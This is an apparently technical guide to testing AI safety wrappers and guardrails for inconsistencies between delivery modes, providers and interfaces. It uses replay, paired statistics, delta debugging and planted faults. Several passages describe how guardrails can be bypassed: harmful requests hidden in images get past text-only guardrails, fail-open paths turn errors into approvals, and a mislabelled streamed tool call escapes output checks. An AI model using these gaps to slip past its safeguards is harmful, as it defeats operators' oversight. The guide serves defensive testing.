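Twitter's *Diffy* (2015), which compares a new version of a web service with the old one, controls for random variation by sending each request to one copy of the new code and two copies of the old code. Any difference between the two old copies must be noise, such as a timestamp or a random number. If the new code differs from the old about as often as the two old copies differ from each other, Diffy ignores the difference. It compares totals because noise can look like a bug on a single request. For example, a random yes-or-no value will match in the two old copies and differ in the new one on 25% of requests.

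Diffy repeats only the old version, but a comparison of modes needs a control for each. Say mode A blocks a prompt with probability 0.9 and mode B with probability 0.7. They disagree on 34% of runs (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). Mode B disagrees with itself on 42%, so a tester who repeated only B would conclude that nothing was wrong. The right yardstick is the average of the two controls, which is 30% here because A disagrees with itself on 18%. If q is B's probability of blocking, the excess over that average is

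p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

The excess is zero only if both modes block the prompt equally often. Because the difference between the two probabilities is squared, the excess is also small when they are close. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give an excess of only 1%.

The control also has to run under the same conditions as the comparison. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model 25,282 benchmark questions at temperature 0. Running the same command again changed 1.31% of the scores from right to wrong or the reverse. Switching to another serving program, a different type of GPU, or one GPU instead of eight each changed 2.4% to 2.8% of the scores, although none of these switches made the model significantly less accurate. If the two modes run on different hardware, a control on one machine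 will underestimate the noise.

Results can also change from day to day. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested several defences against disguised harmful requests. One defence does nothing unless the user sends an image, so running it on plain text repeated the undefended test. The attacks succeeded 69% of the time in one run and 68% in the other, but results the team collected on different days drifted by up to 10 percentage points. As with providers, it is best to test both modes at about the same time, for example by alternating between them.

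### Replaying a recorded response

Replaying one recorded response in every mode removes the largest source of noise, the model itself. If the guardrail is deterministic, as a pattern match is, p is either 0 or 1 and 2p(1 − p) is zero, so any disagreement has to come from the wrapper, its settings or a documented difference between the modes. A guardrail that is itself a language model can still vary a little, for the reasons in the previous section, and the same-mode control will show how much.

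The tester has to decide which recorded steps to play back and which to run live. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software that records each time an AI agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can then play back some of these steps and run the others with new code. In one of the paper's simulated incidents, an agent asked to trade about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The fix caps the order size. The test plays back the model's faulty order and runs the trading tool live, so it fails without the cap and passes with it.

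Chawla and Koul also tried playing back everything, including the tool's result. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in six incidents, and full playback caught none of them because the code under test never ran. Partial playback caught 51. Another 110 couldn't be caught with these recordings because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or led to the same decision anyway. The remaining 31 changed only details that the test didn't check, such as a status label.

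In a safety wrapper, the equivalent mistake is to record the guardrail's verdict along with the model's response. Every mode would then return the recorded verdict, so they would all agree. The 110 undetectable changes are a reason to replay many different responses, because each recording tests only one path through the code.

Replay also misses faults in whatever it replaces. Chronicle stores a streamed response as finished text, which loses the size and timing of the chunks. A wrapper could therefore pass the test even if it drops text when two chunks arrive together or releases a chunk because the guardrail was slow. Recording each chunk with its arrival time can reduce this gap. Chronicle also doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel, and it doesn't yet reproduce recorded errors.

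Replay can also miss bugs in request handling, so that part needs live tests. If the test software tells the wrapper which guardrails to run, it will miss a bug like LiteLLM's, where the wrapper failed to add a guardrail's name to the list. Guardrails that run inside the provider's service as part of the model call need live tests too, because the recorded text never passes through that service.

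Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, argues that a report on any repeated run must state what the tester held fixed. The study tested agents on made-up financial cases and also shows how missing records can look like agreement. One model never called a tool, so its tool records were identical in every run and scored 100% for consistency. When the software couldn't find a decision in an answer, it recorded a default one, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. Two modes in which no guardrail ran would also agree perfectly, so a tester should record "no verdict" separately from "safe".

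### A paired test for live comparisons

Suppose a live test of 1,000 prompts gives these counts:

| | Blocked in mode B | Not blocked in mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked in mode A | 120 | 18 |
| Not blocked in mode A | 4 | 858 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 22 prompts on which the modes disagree. If both modes block each prompt with the same probability, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of four or fewer heads in 22 tosses is

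(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2²² = 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.0022.

A split of 4 to 18 in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided p-value, or about 0.004. Noise alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 230 tests.

Comparing the totals would have missed the difference. Mode A blocked 138 prompts and mode B blocked 124, and a standard test for two separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.35. That test treats variation among the prompts as noise, although both modes received the same prompts. Kübler and colleagues calculate that this mistake typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when a model is compared with a compressed version of itself.

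The traditional advice for small samples is to use the exact calculation above, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and a 5% threshold, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2.0%. The mid-p version's rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the example, the mid-p version lowers the p-value from 0.0043 to 0.0026, so both versions lead to the same conclusion.

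A low p-value makes noise an unlikely explanation, but the tester can't tell from it which mode is wrong or whether the vendor intended the difference. The test also misses faults that cancel out. If 11 prompts were blocked only in A and 11 only in B, the p-value would be 1. The same-mode control can expose this case. If repeat runs of each mode gave different results on only three prompts, 22 differences between modes would be too many to attribute to noise.

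Disagreement rates can't replace the paired test. Kübler and colleagues compared two 8-bit versions of the Llama model with the original. One changed 8.7% of the scores and the other 9.0%, but only the second had a significant drop in accuracy, of 0.79 percentage points. They also found a probable software bug. A 4-bit version of a larger Llama model scored 18% in vLLM, while the original scored 57%. The drop was much smaller in a spot check with another serving program, which suggested that vLLM was the cause.

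The choice of prompts affects what the test can detect. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose scores are unlikely to change, because they take resources to run and add no information. This helps find a small shift in a classifier's threshold, which shows up mainly on borderline texts. Clear violations are better for finding skipped checks, because a working mode blocks nearly all of them, so their results contain little noise. The prompts should also be independent of each other. If the 18 prompts blocked only in A are rewordings of a single request, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 18.

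### When no pair disagrees

A test with no disagreements still leaves room for a rare bug. If the modes truly disagree on a share d of prompts, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent pairs is (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of d at which this chance falls to 5%:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule for complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. For 1,000 pairs of runs, the bound is 0.3%. A test of that size would have a 14% chance of missing a bug that affects one prompt in 500.

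For skipped checks, n should include only texts that the guardrail ought to catch. If 950 of the 1,000 prompts are harmless, both modes will let them through whether or not the guardrail runs. The other 50 give a bound of about 6%, which is 20 times the 0.3% bound calculated from all 1,000.

### Repeated runs and many pairs of modes

When a live pair disagrees, the tester can rerun the same prompt several times in each mode. If mode A blocks it in ten new runs out of ten and mode B in none, noise is a very poor explanation. If both modes had the same probability p of blocking the prompt, the chance of that result would be p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is at most about one in a million. The tester should exclude the original pair from the count, because the prompt was chosen for having produced a disagreement. A persistent difference can still be documented behavior rather than a bug, just as a metamorphic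 test can fail every time because the tester changed the prompt's meaning.

The number of runs needed depends on the temperature. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1, the label of a single response at temperature 0 matched the majority label of five responses for 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1, agreement fell to 90.3%, and using the majority label of three responses raised it only to 94.8%.

Both modes need the same number of runs. If each run has a 90% chance of one verdict and a 10% chance of the other, k runs all agree with probability 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ. Khatchadourian calculates this as 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, so a mode run eight times will look less stable than one run three times.

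Runs of the same prompt tend to give the same result, so ten runs of 1,000 prompts aren't 10,000 independent pairs. One simple solution is to calculate how often each mode blocked each prompt and compare those rates prompt by prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, proposes a more complete solution that uses statistical models to estimate the difficulty of each item and separate the sources of variation.

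Testing many modes also produces more false alarms. A system with 24 modes has 276 pairs, so even if all the modes behaved identically, a 5% threshold would allow up to about 14 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/276 ≈ 0.0002. The example's p-value of 0.004 would then no longer be significant. Comparing every mode with a single reference mode needs only 23 tests, but 0.004 is still above the resulting threshold of about 0.002. A practical answer is to treat the result as tentative and repeat that one comparison with new prompts, for which the ordinary 5% threshold is enough.

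Sometimes it helps to combine comparisons. Suppose a tester compares streamed with complete responses at six providers, using different prompts for each, and finds three disagreements at every provider, all in the same direction. Each result alone has a p-value of 0.25, but the pooled result is 18 to 0, with a p-value below 0.00001. Kübler and colleagues find such pooling most powerful when a fault affects every test in the same way. If the fault affected only one provider, the other five would dilute the effect. For that case, Kübler and colleagues recommend a separate test based on the largest single difference.

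### When one disagreement is enough

A statistical test estimates how often noise would produce a result, and noise never produces a mismatch between modes when the guardrail searches for a canary's exact text. Suppose a policy blocks a made-up code word and the tester replays a response that contains it. If complete-response mode blocks the response and streaming mode delivers it every time, that one canary can prove a bug, much as one wrong checksum from a Csmith program proves that a compiler is faulty.

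A miss in one mode proves a bug only if the policy applies to both modes, blocking is turned on in both, and no documented limit explains the miss, such as a design that checks the text only after delivery. The tester should also repeat the run to rule out a brief outage, since some filters are designed to let text through when they fail. In a live test, the tester has to confirm that the model wrote the code word, because otherwise the guardrail had nothing to catch.

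If streaming mode misses the canary in only three of 100 runs, the guardrail's pattern match still can't be causing the variation. A time-out or a server with old settings is more likely. When a classifier has to recognise the canary, a miss is weaker evidence of a bug, because even a very reliable classifier may miss it occasionally.

### Refusals that hide a dead guardrail

A live test that records only whether the user got an answer can overlook a guardrail that never runs, because the model may refuse by itself. If an input guardrail blocks a share g of harmful requests and the model refuses a share r of the rest, the share that goes unanswered is

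g + (1 − g)r.

A cautious model that refuses 95% of harmful requests (r = 0.95), combined with a guardrail that blocks 90% of them, stops 99.5% in total. If the guardrail stops running, the total only falls to 95%. With a permissive model that refuses 20% (r = 0.2), the same failure lowers the total from 92% to 20%.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many refusals guardrails caused. In their systems, a block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so they counted blocks by searching for that exact message and counted the model's own refusals separately. The table shows the results for WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

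| What the guardrail received | Guardrail's blocks | Model's refusals | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't occur in real use because a deployed guardrail never receives the undisguised request. Zhang and colleagues included it because some evaluations give the guardrail that text, which makes it look much better than it is.

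The total number of refusals would have hidden the complete failure of a text-only guardrail. When the requests were in images, one model refused 100 of 100 with a guardrail that reads images and 91 with a text-only guardrail. The image-reading guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guardrail produced none of the 91. The difference was obvious with a more permissive model. 60% of the attacks succeeded with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images.

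Harmless requests helped identify the cause. The text-only guardrails blocked none of the 100 harmful and 200 harmless requests in images, although they distinguished between the two kinds when the requests came as text. A guardrail that gives every input the same verdict in one mode, but varied verdicts in another, is probably not receiving the content in the first mode. Here the cause was a known limit of the guardrails, but a wrapper that dropped the text by mistake would produce the same pattern.

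Zhang and colleagues warn against counting messages that merely resemble the block message, because this counts some of the model's own refusals as blocks. Outsiders who don't know the exact message have to infer whether the guardrail or the model refused from clues such as status codes, timing and wording. The guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, since the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway.

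Replaying a recorded response avoids this problem for output guardrails, because the response can't change into a refusal. For input guardrails, a tester can use a harmless canary that the model has no reason to refuse.

### Errors made by automatic judges

Live tests produce too many responses for people to read, so testers often have another model label them. This judge can introduce false differences between modes. Larsen's judge gave different labels to up to 3.6% of pairs of identical responses, depending on the model. At that rate, 1,000 identical pairs would produce about 36 false disagreements, more than the 22 in the example above.

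Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models with two judge models, one Llama and one Qwen. The judges agreed closely on how often each model refused harmless prompts (correlation 0.990), but much less on how often each gave harmful answers (0.356). One Llama model gave harmful answers to 0.11% of harmful prompts according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. If a tester used a different judge for each mode, one mode could appear to give harmful answers ten times as often as the other even if the two were identical.

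The judges disagreed most about responses that give partial or indirect help, or start with a warning. One researcher checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. The paper describes all 50 as disagreements between the judges, but that can't be right, because the researcher could then have agreed with at most one judge per case, and the two counts add up to 88. So the check doesn't settle which judge is better.

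The choice of labels also affects how many prompts appear inconsistent. When Larsen's judge could choose between refusal, partial answer and full answer, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once across 20 settings. For the same responses, counting partial answers as full answers lowered this to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%.

A judge can also hide a difference between modes. If it labels both a guardrail's block and a model's refusal as "refusal", a mode with a broken guardrail may look the same as one with a working guardrail. Zhang and colleagues automatically count empty responses as refusals because a provider's filters may have caused them. In a comparison of providers, that rule would also count failed requests as refusals.

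A tester can answer most questions about a wrapper without a judge, using the recorded verdict, the stop reason and the exact block message. A judge is useful for deciding whether the model itself refused. The same judge should label responses from both modes without being told which mode produced them. When two responses are identical, the tester can reuse the first label for the second.

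## Building a cross-mode test for a safety wrapper

A cross-mode test replays recorded responses through a wrapper in several modes and looks for differences that nobody intended. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State which modes must agree, what they must agree on, and which exceptions the vendors document.
2. Choose which combinations of settings to run.
3. Replay each response in each chosen mode, and save one record per run in a common format.
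4. Compare the records with the rules from step 1, and set aside differences that a documented exception explains.
5. Reduce each remaining disagreement to the shortest response and the fewest changed settings that still produce it.
6. Group the reduced cases by cause.
7. Fix each confirmed bug and keep its reduced case as a regression test, which runs again whenever the wrapper changes.

The best place to insert a recorded response is where the provider's API would normally reply. The tester points the wrapper at a small server that returns the recording in each provider's format, so the wrapper's code for building requests, attaching guardrails and reading streams runs as usual. Testing guardrails inside a provider's service still requires live calls, with same-mode controls and paired tests.

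### Rules and their exceptions

The rules should come from the operator's policy and the vendors' documentation, not from the wrapper's code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. One AI agent read a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code, and listed the checks the call needed. Another listed the checks in the code without seeing the first list. The team kept the two apart because someone who reads the code first tends to overlook the checks it omits. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, only 5.3% met all the expected requirements.

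A cross-mode test can look for two of the recurring gaps. In 28 of the 40 systems, some checks held on the main path through the code but not on others. In 30 systems, the code sometimes used a default and continued after an invalid reply. The team judged only 290 of the 1,697 gaps to be exploitable, so comparing modes will likely also turn up real inconsistencies that put nobody at risk.

The table gives six rules for a wrapper. "Fail-open" means the wrapper lets text through when a guardrail breaks down, and "fail-closed" means it blocks the text.

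| What the tester changes | What should hold | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The points where a stream splits into chunks | The final verdict stays the same | Checks that judge partial text or a limited window |
| A guardrail's threshold, to a stricter one | Blocked text stays blocked | A masking step that hides text from later checks; random verdicts |
| The list of guardrails, by adding an independent one that can block | Blocked text stays blocked | Pipelines in which a later pass overrides an earlier failure |
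| The field that holds the canary | The guardrail still receives it | Fields and routes that the operator or vendor excludes |
| The provider, with the same replayed text | Verdict and enforcement stay the same | Guardrails that the provider runs itself; different error formats |
| The guardrail's health, by forcing an error | The wrapper follows its stated fail-open or fail-closed rule | Separate rules for separate kinds of error |

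For the first rule, the tester has to know which verdict is final. Cisco AI Defense documents a gateway that uses only pattern matching while a response streams, because a language model would be too slow to check each chunk. The gateway holds back and scans the first 1,024 bytes by default, then scans again each time at least 500 new characters arrive. Once the response is complete, it runs a full inspection. This can flag text that passed every earlier scan, so the tester should compare its verdict with the one for a response delivered all at once. In observe mode, which only logs, the gateway skips the scans during streaming, so switching enforcement off also changes which checks run.

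Frost's method is a good model for choosing the splits. He divided each of 10,000 generated texts in ten random ways. He also took texts known to break a rule and split each in two at every possible character. Randomly generated texts may never match anything, and two versions that both match nothing will agree, so Frost required every known violation to trigger the intended rule. He counted a crash, a time-out or a missing answer as a failed run.

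The second and third rules depend on how the guardrails connect. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes two arrangements. In a simple policy, all guardrails run in parallel and any failure blocks the request, so adding a guardrail can't unblock anything. In a pipeline, the operator can send text that fails one guardrail to a second and allow it if it passes there, so adding the second guardrail can unblock text.

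A pipeline can also rerun a guardrail after a failure, which helps with brief outages. But if the guardrail's verdicts vary and it wrongly passes a certain harmful text in 10% of runs, a second attempt raises the chance that the text gets through to 19% (1 − 0.9²). Pipelines can pass masked text to the next step as well. If a stricter masking step removes a word that a later step would have blocked, the user gets a redacted answer instead of a block.

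Exceptions to the fourth rule can be broad. The gateway that API7 documents runs no guardrails on file uploads or downloads, regardless of the operator's settings. LiteLLM can omit system messages, which hold the operator's standing instructions, from the text it sends for inspection. A missed canary in either place isn't a wrapper bug, but the operator may still want to know about it.

Checking whether a wrapper fails open or closed takes more than one test. According to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, LiteLLM returns an error by default if it can't reach the Vigil Guard guardrail. Mend's *Error handling* describes the opposite default for a different library, where the request can continue after a guardrail fails. Fiddler, another guardrail vendor, has separate settings for two kinds of failure. By default, the gateway blocks the text if it can't reach Fiddler's service but allows it if a check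 inside the service doesn't finish. A tester who only disconnected the service would see a block and might conclude that every failure leads to one.

Weng and colleagues found a worse case in a coding agent, where one function asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy. Five of the function's six return paths allowed the action, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Later safeguards would have blocked the action if they had received an error, but the function had already turned the error into an approval. The tester should therefore force several kinds of error in each mode, such as a lost connection, a time-out, an empty reply and a malformed one.

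### One record for every run

Each record should contain the settings, the exact text that the guardrail received, and:

- the verdict, with the rule that triggered it, or "no verdict" if no check ran
- the enforcement
- the text that reached the user before any block
- any redactions
- any error
- the log entry

Products report these things differently, so most of the programming work is translating their signals. API7's gateway, for example, reports a block as a content-filter result in chat, in Anthropic's error format on a second interface, and in a form that depends on the provider on a third. The tester should record all of them as "block". Fiddler returns one of three actions (none, intervened or blocked), which translate directly into nothing, redact and block. Mend's library distinguishes a guardrail that crashed from one that triggered enforcement, and the common record should keep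 that distinction.

Logs can supply part of the record. LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails* lists the guardrail's full response, its duration and its start and end times among the logged fields. But a log entry doesn't prove that the wrapper acted on a verdict. The Guardrails AI library logs a failed check before taking the action the developer configured, so the log entry could be correct even if the action then goes wrong. The tester also has to save what the user received.

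### Choosing runs by pairs of settings

Suppose the bank's wrapper has five settings that could matter: delivery (complete or streamed), provider (A, B or C), interface (chat or agent), the content that holds the canary (prose, code or a tool call), and enforcement (block or log only). These make 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of settings occurs together in at least one run. There are 57 pairs here, and each run contains ten of them. At least nine runs are necessary, because each of the three providers has to meet each of the three content types. These nine are enough:

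| Run | Delivery | Provider | Interface | Content | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete | A | Chat | Prose | Block |
| 2 | Stream | A | Agent | Code | Log only |
| 3 | Stream | A | Agent | Tool call | Block |
| 4 | Stream | B | Agent | Prose | Log only |
| 5 | Complete | B | Agent | Code | Block |
| 6 | Stream | B | Chat | Tool call | Log only |
| 7 | Stream | C | Agent | Prose | Block |
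| 8 | Stream | C | Chat | Code | Block |
| 9 | Complete | C | Agent | Tool call | Log only |

Run 6, for instance, covers provider B with the chat interface. Testers call this kind of table a covering array. Because the type of content differs between runs, each run needs a reference run with the same type. Run 1 is the reference for prose, and two extra runs with run 1's other settings are the references for code and tool calls, so the test has 11 runs.

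This saving is worthwhile only if few faults need three or more particular settings at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected evidence on this from several kinds of software. Of 342 medical device recalls for software faults, 109 had reports detailed enough to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.

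A third result, from planning software for a NASA spacecraft, is less encouraging. Tests of all pairs caught over 80% of two classes of bug, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. A safety wrapper consists largely of interfaces between other programs, so the lower figure may be the better guide. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs alone is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for very strong assurance. None of this evidence comes from safety wrappers. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, says the method assumes that complex combinations are rare.

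In the bank's test, a fault might occur only with one particular combination of delivery, provider and content type. The nine runs cover half of the 18 possible combinations. Covering all combinations of three settings would take at least 18 runs.

*M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out that how the tester defines the settings also matters. If the tester treats provider and interface as one setting with six values, pairwise testing needs at least 18 runs, but those runs cover every provider–interface combination with every content type. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. A streaming wrapper's behaviour can depend on the order and timing of chunks, so the tester should vary the chunk boundaries separately, as in the first rule.

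Some combinations may be impossible. If provider B doesn't support tool calls, the tester has to drop run 6. That run is also the only one that combines chat with tool calls, chat with log-only enforcement, and chat with provider B. Switching runs 4 and 9 to the chat interface restores all three pairs, so eight runs are enough. Finding the smallest set of runs is hard in general when some pairs are impossible, and *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) notes that testers often patch a solution to the unrestricted problem, as in this example.

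### Reducing a disagreement

A disagreement may involve a long response and several changed settings, of which only a few matter. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes a way to remove the rest automatically, called delta debugging. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the failing input into two parts and test each.
2. If one part still fails by itself, keep only that part and return to step 1.
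3. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and test what remains. If that still fails, keep it and continue with parts of the same size.
4. If nothing smaller fails, split the input into twice as many parts and try again.
5. Stop when the parts can't get any smaller and removing any single one makes the failure disappear.

For an input with c pieces, this takes at most c² + 3c tests. If a single piece causes the failure, and every test that contains it fails, about 2 log₂ c tests are enough. For a response of 100 sentences, these limits are 10,300 and about 13. In Zeller's main example, a crash in the Mozilla browser, the algorithm reduced 95 user actions to three and a page of 896 lines to one line. This took 139 tests and 35 minutes on a computer of the time.

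The method works on settings too. The GCC compiler crashed on one program, but not when Zeller turned on all 31 optimisation options from the manual. The algorithm took seven tests to find an option that prevented the crash, and seven more to find another. For a wrapper, the tester can start with two modes that give different results and change one mode's settings to match the other's, one setting at a time.

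The definition of failure has to be narrow, or the algorithm may produce an input that triggers a different bug. Zeller fed a million random characters to a program called FLEX, which crashed. The input shrank to 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but only to 6,749 when the program had to crash in the same place. For a wrapper, "complete-response mode blocks the code word and streaming mode delivers it" is a better condition than "the modes differ", which is too loose.

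Delta debugging also needs repeatable results, which is another reason to replay recorded responses. Zeller's algorithm has a third outcome, "unresolved", for tests that don't give a clear answer, and a run in which the guardrail timed out should count as unresolved. Newer versions, such as the one in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025), use earlier results to skip tests that are unlikely to fail. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) recommends making this reduction a routine part of automated testing.

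### A worked example

Suppose the bank's policy forbids a made-up code word in output but allows it in input, because staff may need to type it. The tester prepares a recorded response with eight parts: six sentences, a tool call that sends an e-mail containing the code word, and a closing sentence. The tester moves the code word into a sentence for the prose run and into a code block for the code run.

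In the nine runs, the guardrail flags the code word every time except in runs 3 and 6. Those two have different providers, interfaces and enforcement settings, and share only streaming and tool calls. In run 6, the user would have received the code word anyway, because enforcement was off, so only the recorded verdict shows that something went wrong. In run 3, the user received a text that the wrapper should have blocked. The records for run 3 and its reference are:

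| | Reference run | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Complete, A, chat, tool call, block | Stream, A, agent, tool call, block |
| Code word reached the guardrail | Yes | Yes |
| Label on that text | Output | Input |
| Verdict | Unsafe | Safe |
| Enforcement | Block | Nothing |
| Text delivered | None | All eight parts |
| Redactions | None | None |
| Error | None | None |
| Log entry | Code word found | No match |

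No documented exception covers this difference. The tester first reduces the settings. Switching run 3 back to the chat interface changes nothing, but switching it back to complete delivery makes the disagreement disappear. The tester then keeps every other setting fixed and reduces the response, comparing the two forms of delivery at each step:

| Test | Parts kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | Agree (no code word) |
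| 2 | 5–8 | Disagree, so keep these |
| 3 | 5, 6 | Agree (no code word) |
| 4 | 7, 8 | Agree (both block) |
| 5 | 5 | Agree (no code word) |
| 6 | 6 | Agree (no code word) |
| 7 | 7 | Agree (both block) |
| 8 | 8 | Agree (no code word) |
| 9 | 6, 7, 8 | Disagree, so keep these |
| 10 | 6, 8 | Agree (no code word) |
| 11 | 6, 7 | Disagree |

The reduction stops at one sentence followed by the tool call, because removing either part makes the modes agree. Test 7 is the best clue to the cause because it shows that the wrapper handles a streamed tool call correctly if nothing comes before it.

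The tester now looks at the code that labels streamed text. The wrapper opens a buffer for each response and labels it "output". When the stream changes from prose to a tool call, the wrapper opens a second buffer, whose label defaults to "input". The guardrail therefore applies the input rules to the tool call and does not flag it. A tool call at the start of a response goes into the first buffer, which has the right label, so a streaming test with only a tool call in the response would have missed the bug.

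Run 6 reduces to the same two parts as run 3 and shows the same wrong label, so the two runs belong in one group. Grouping by the record works better than grouping by the text, because one bug can affect many responses that look nothing alike. The four families Liao used are a good starting point. Cases where the guardrail applied an outdated rule are worth separating, because the fix is to load the current rule.

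The fix in the example copies the label from the first buffer to the second. The regression test streams the sentence and the tool call, and requires the label "output", the verdict "unsafe" and a block. The developer should also run the test on the old version to confirm that it fails there, because a test that passes on both versions wouldn't catch the bug if it came back.

### Planting faults to test the test

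If the next full run finds no disagreements, the wrapper may be sound or the test may be weak. To find out which, the tester can break copies of the wrapper on purpose and count how many of the faults the test catches. Programmers call this mutation testing. Offutt and Untch, in *Mutation 2000*, describe the usual terms. A copy with one planted fault is a mutant, and a test kills it by producing a different result from the original program. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. The mutation score leaves them out:

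score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The planted faults can be simple. According to Offutt and Untch, tests that detect all the simple faults in a program also detect most of the complex ones, an idea with experimental and theoretical support. A sample of them may be enough. In one study, running a random 10% of the mutants was only 16% less effective than running them all. Those results come from ordinary programs, and wrappers may differ.

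The table shows eight faults that a tester might plant in the bank's wrapper. The test performs the 11 runs described above, once with a working guardrail and once with a forced time-out. The policy requires the wrapper to fail closed.

| Planted fault | Comparing modes | Checking against the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call after prose in a stream gets the label "input" | Caught | Caught |
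| Responses from provider B skip the guardrail | Caught | Caught |
| Streams continue after an "unsafe" verdict | Caught | Caught |
| The agent interface treats a time-out as "safe" | Caught | Caught |
| The code word is missing from the policy in every mode | Missed | Caught |
| A stream releases its last chunk before checking it | Missed | Missed |
| Only streamed tool calls from provider C skip the guardrail | Missed | Missed |
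| Two independent guardrails run in the opposite order | Equivalent | Equivalent |

Comparing modes catches four of the seven faults that count toward the score, or 57%. Checking each run against the expected result catches five, or 71%. The fifth is the missing code word, the only fault that every mode shares, so comparing them can't reveal it.

Both methods miss two faults, but changes to the test could expose them. One was missed because the canary was in the seventh part of the response, so the last chunk contained nothing forbidden. Adding a response that ends with the canary would expose this fault. The other appears only when three particular settings are combined. None of the nine runs combines them, but the full set of 72 would.

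The score depends on which faults the tester thinks to plant. Someone who plants only faults like the ones already found will get a high score and learn little, so it is better to take examples from bug fixes in several frameworks. It also helps if one person plants the faults and another, who doesn't know what they are, builds the test.

### Costs

Suppose the tester has 100 recorded responses for each content type. The 11 runs then take 1,100 replays, 600 streamed and 500 complete. If the wrapper checks each stream ten times, the guardrail performs 6,500 checks. Running them one after another takes about 54 minutes at half a second each, Cloudflare's figure for a typical check. All 72 combinations would need 39,600 checks, which would take five and a half hours. With replay, an operator could run the nine combinations and their references after every change to the code, and the full set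 overnight.

Live calls cost more because the model has to generate every response and each mode needs a second run as a control. The 11 runs would need 2,200 model responses, and the full set would need 14,400. At 500 tokens per response and an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the 11 runs would cost about $17 and the full set about $108, not counting input tokens or the guardrail's own charges.

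Staff time probably costs more than either. Fiddler estimates that it takes about ten minutes to set up a new LiteLLM installation and verify one block, one redaction and one allowed request, but that checks only one mode. There seems to be no published estimate for a whole cross-mode test. One engineer might need one or two weeks to build the replay server, translate each product's signals into the common record and write down the exceptions. Sorting the first results would take another ten hours if there were 20 groups of differences and each took half an hour, as it can for a novice comparing JavaScript engines. Later runs should take much less time, because the exceptions are already recorded and the fixed bugs no longer produce differences.

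### Who can run the test

The wrapper's developer can do all of this, including reading the labels, forcing errors and planting faults. A customer who runs an open-source gateway on its own servers has nearly the same access. LiteLLM also lets customers send sample messages to a pipeline and see each step's outcome, the action taken and the timing. This quickly checks the pipeline's logic, but it may not use the code that attaches guardrails to real requests, so the customer should also send the same messages by the normal route and compare the results.

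A customer whose provider runs the guardrails can't insert a recorded response or force an error inside the service. If the service allows custom forbidden words, the customer can add a canary word, ask the model to repeat it, and send the request through each product and form of delivery. Any verdicts the provider returns may show whether a check ran.

An outside auditor with only an ordinary account sees only what users receive. The auditor can find that a request is blocked in one product but not in another, as with Grok's image restrictions, but can't determine why. If the model itself refuses a request, the auditor may also miss that a guardrail never runs. A useful audit needs a test copy of the wrapper, permission to add a canary rule, and the records for each run. The auditor could also choose some of the planted faults, have the developer add them to the test copy without telling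 the operator's testers, and count how many the testers find.
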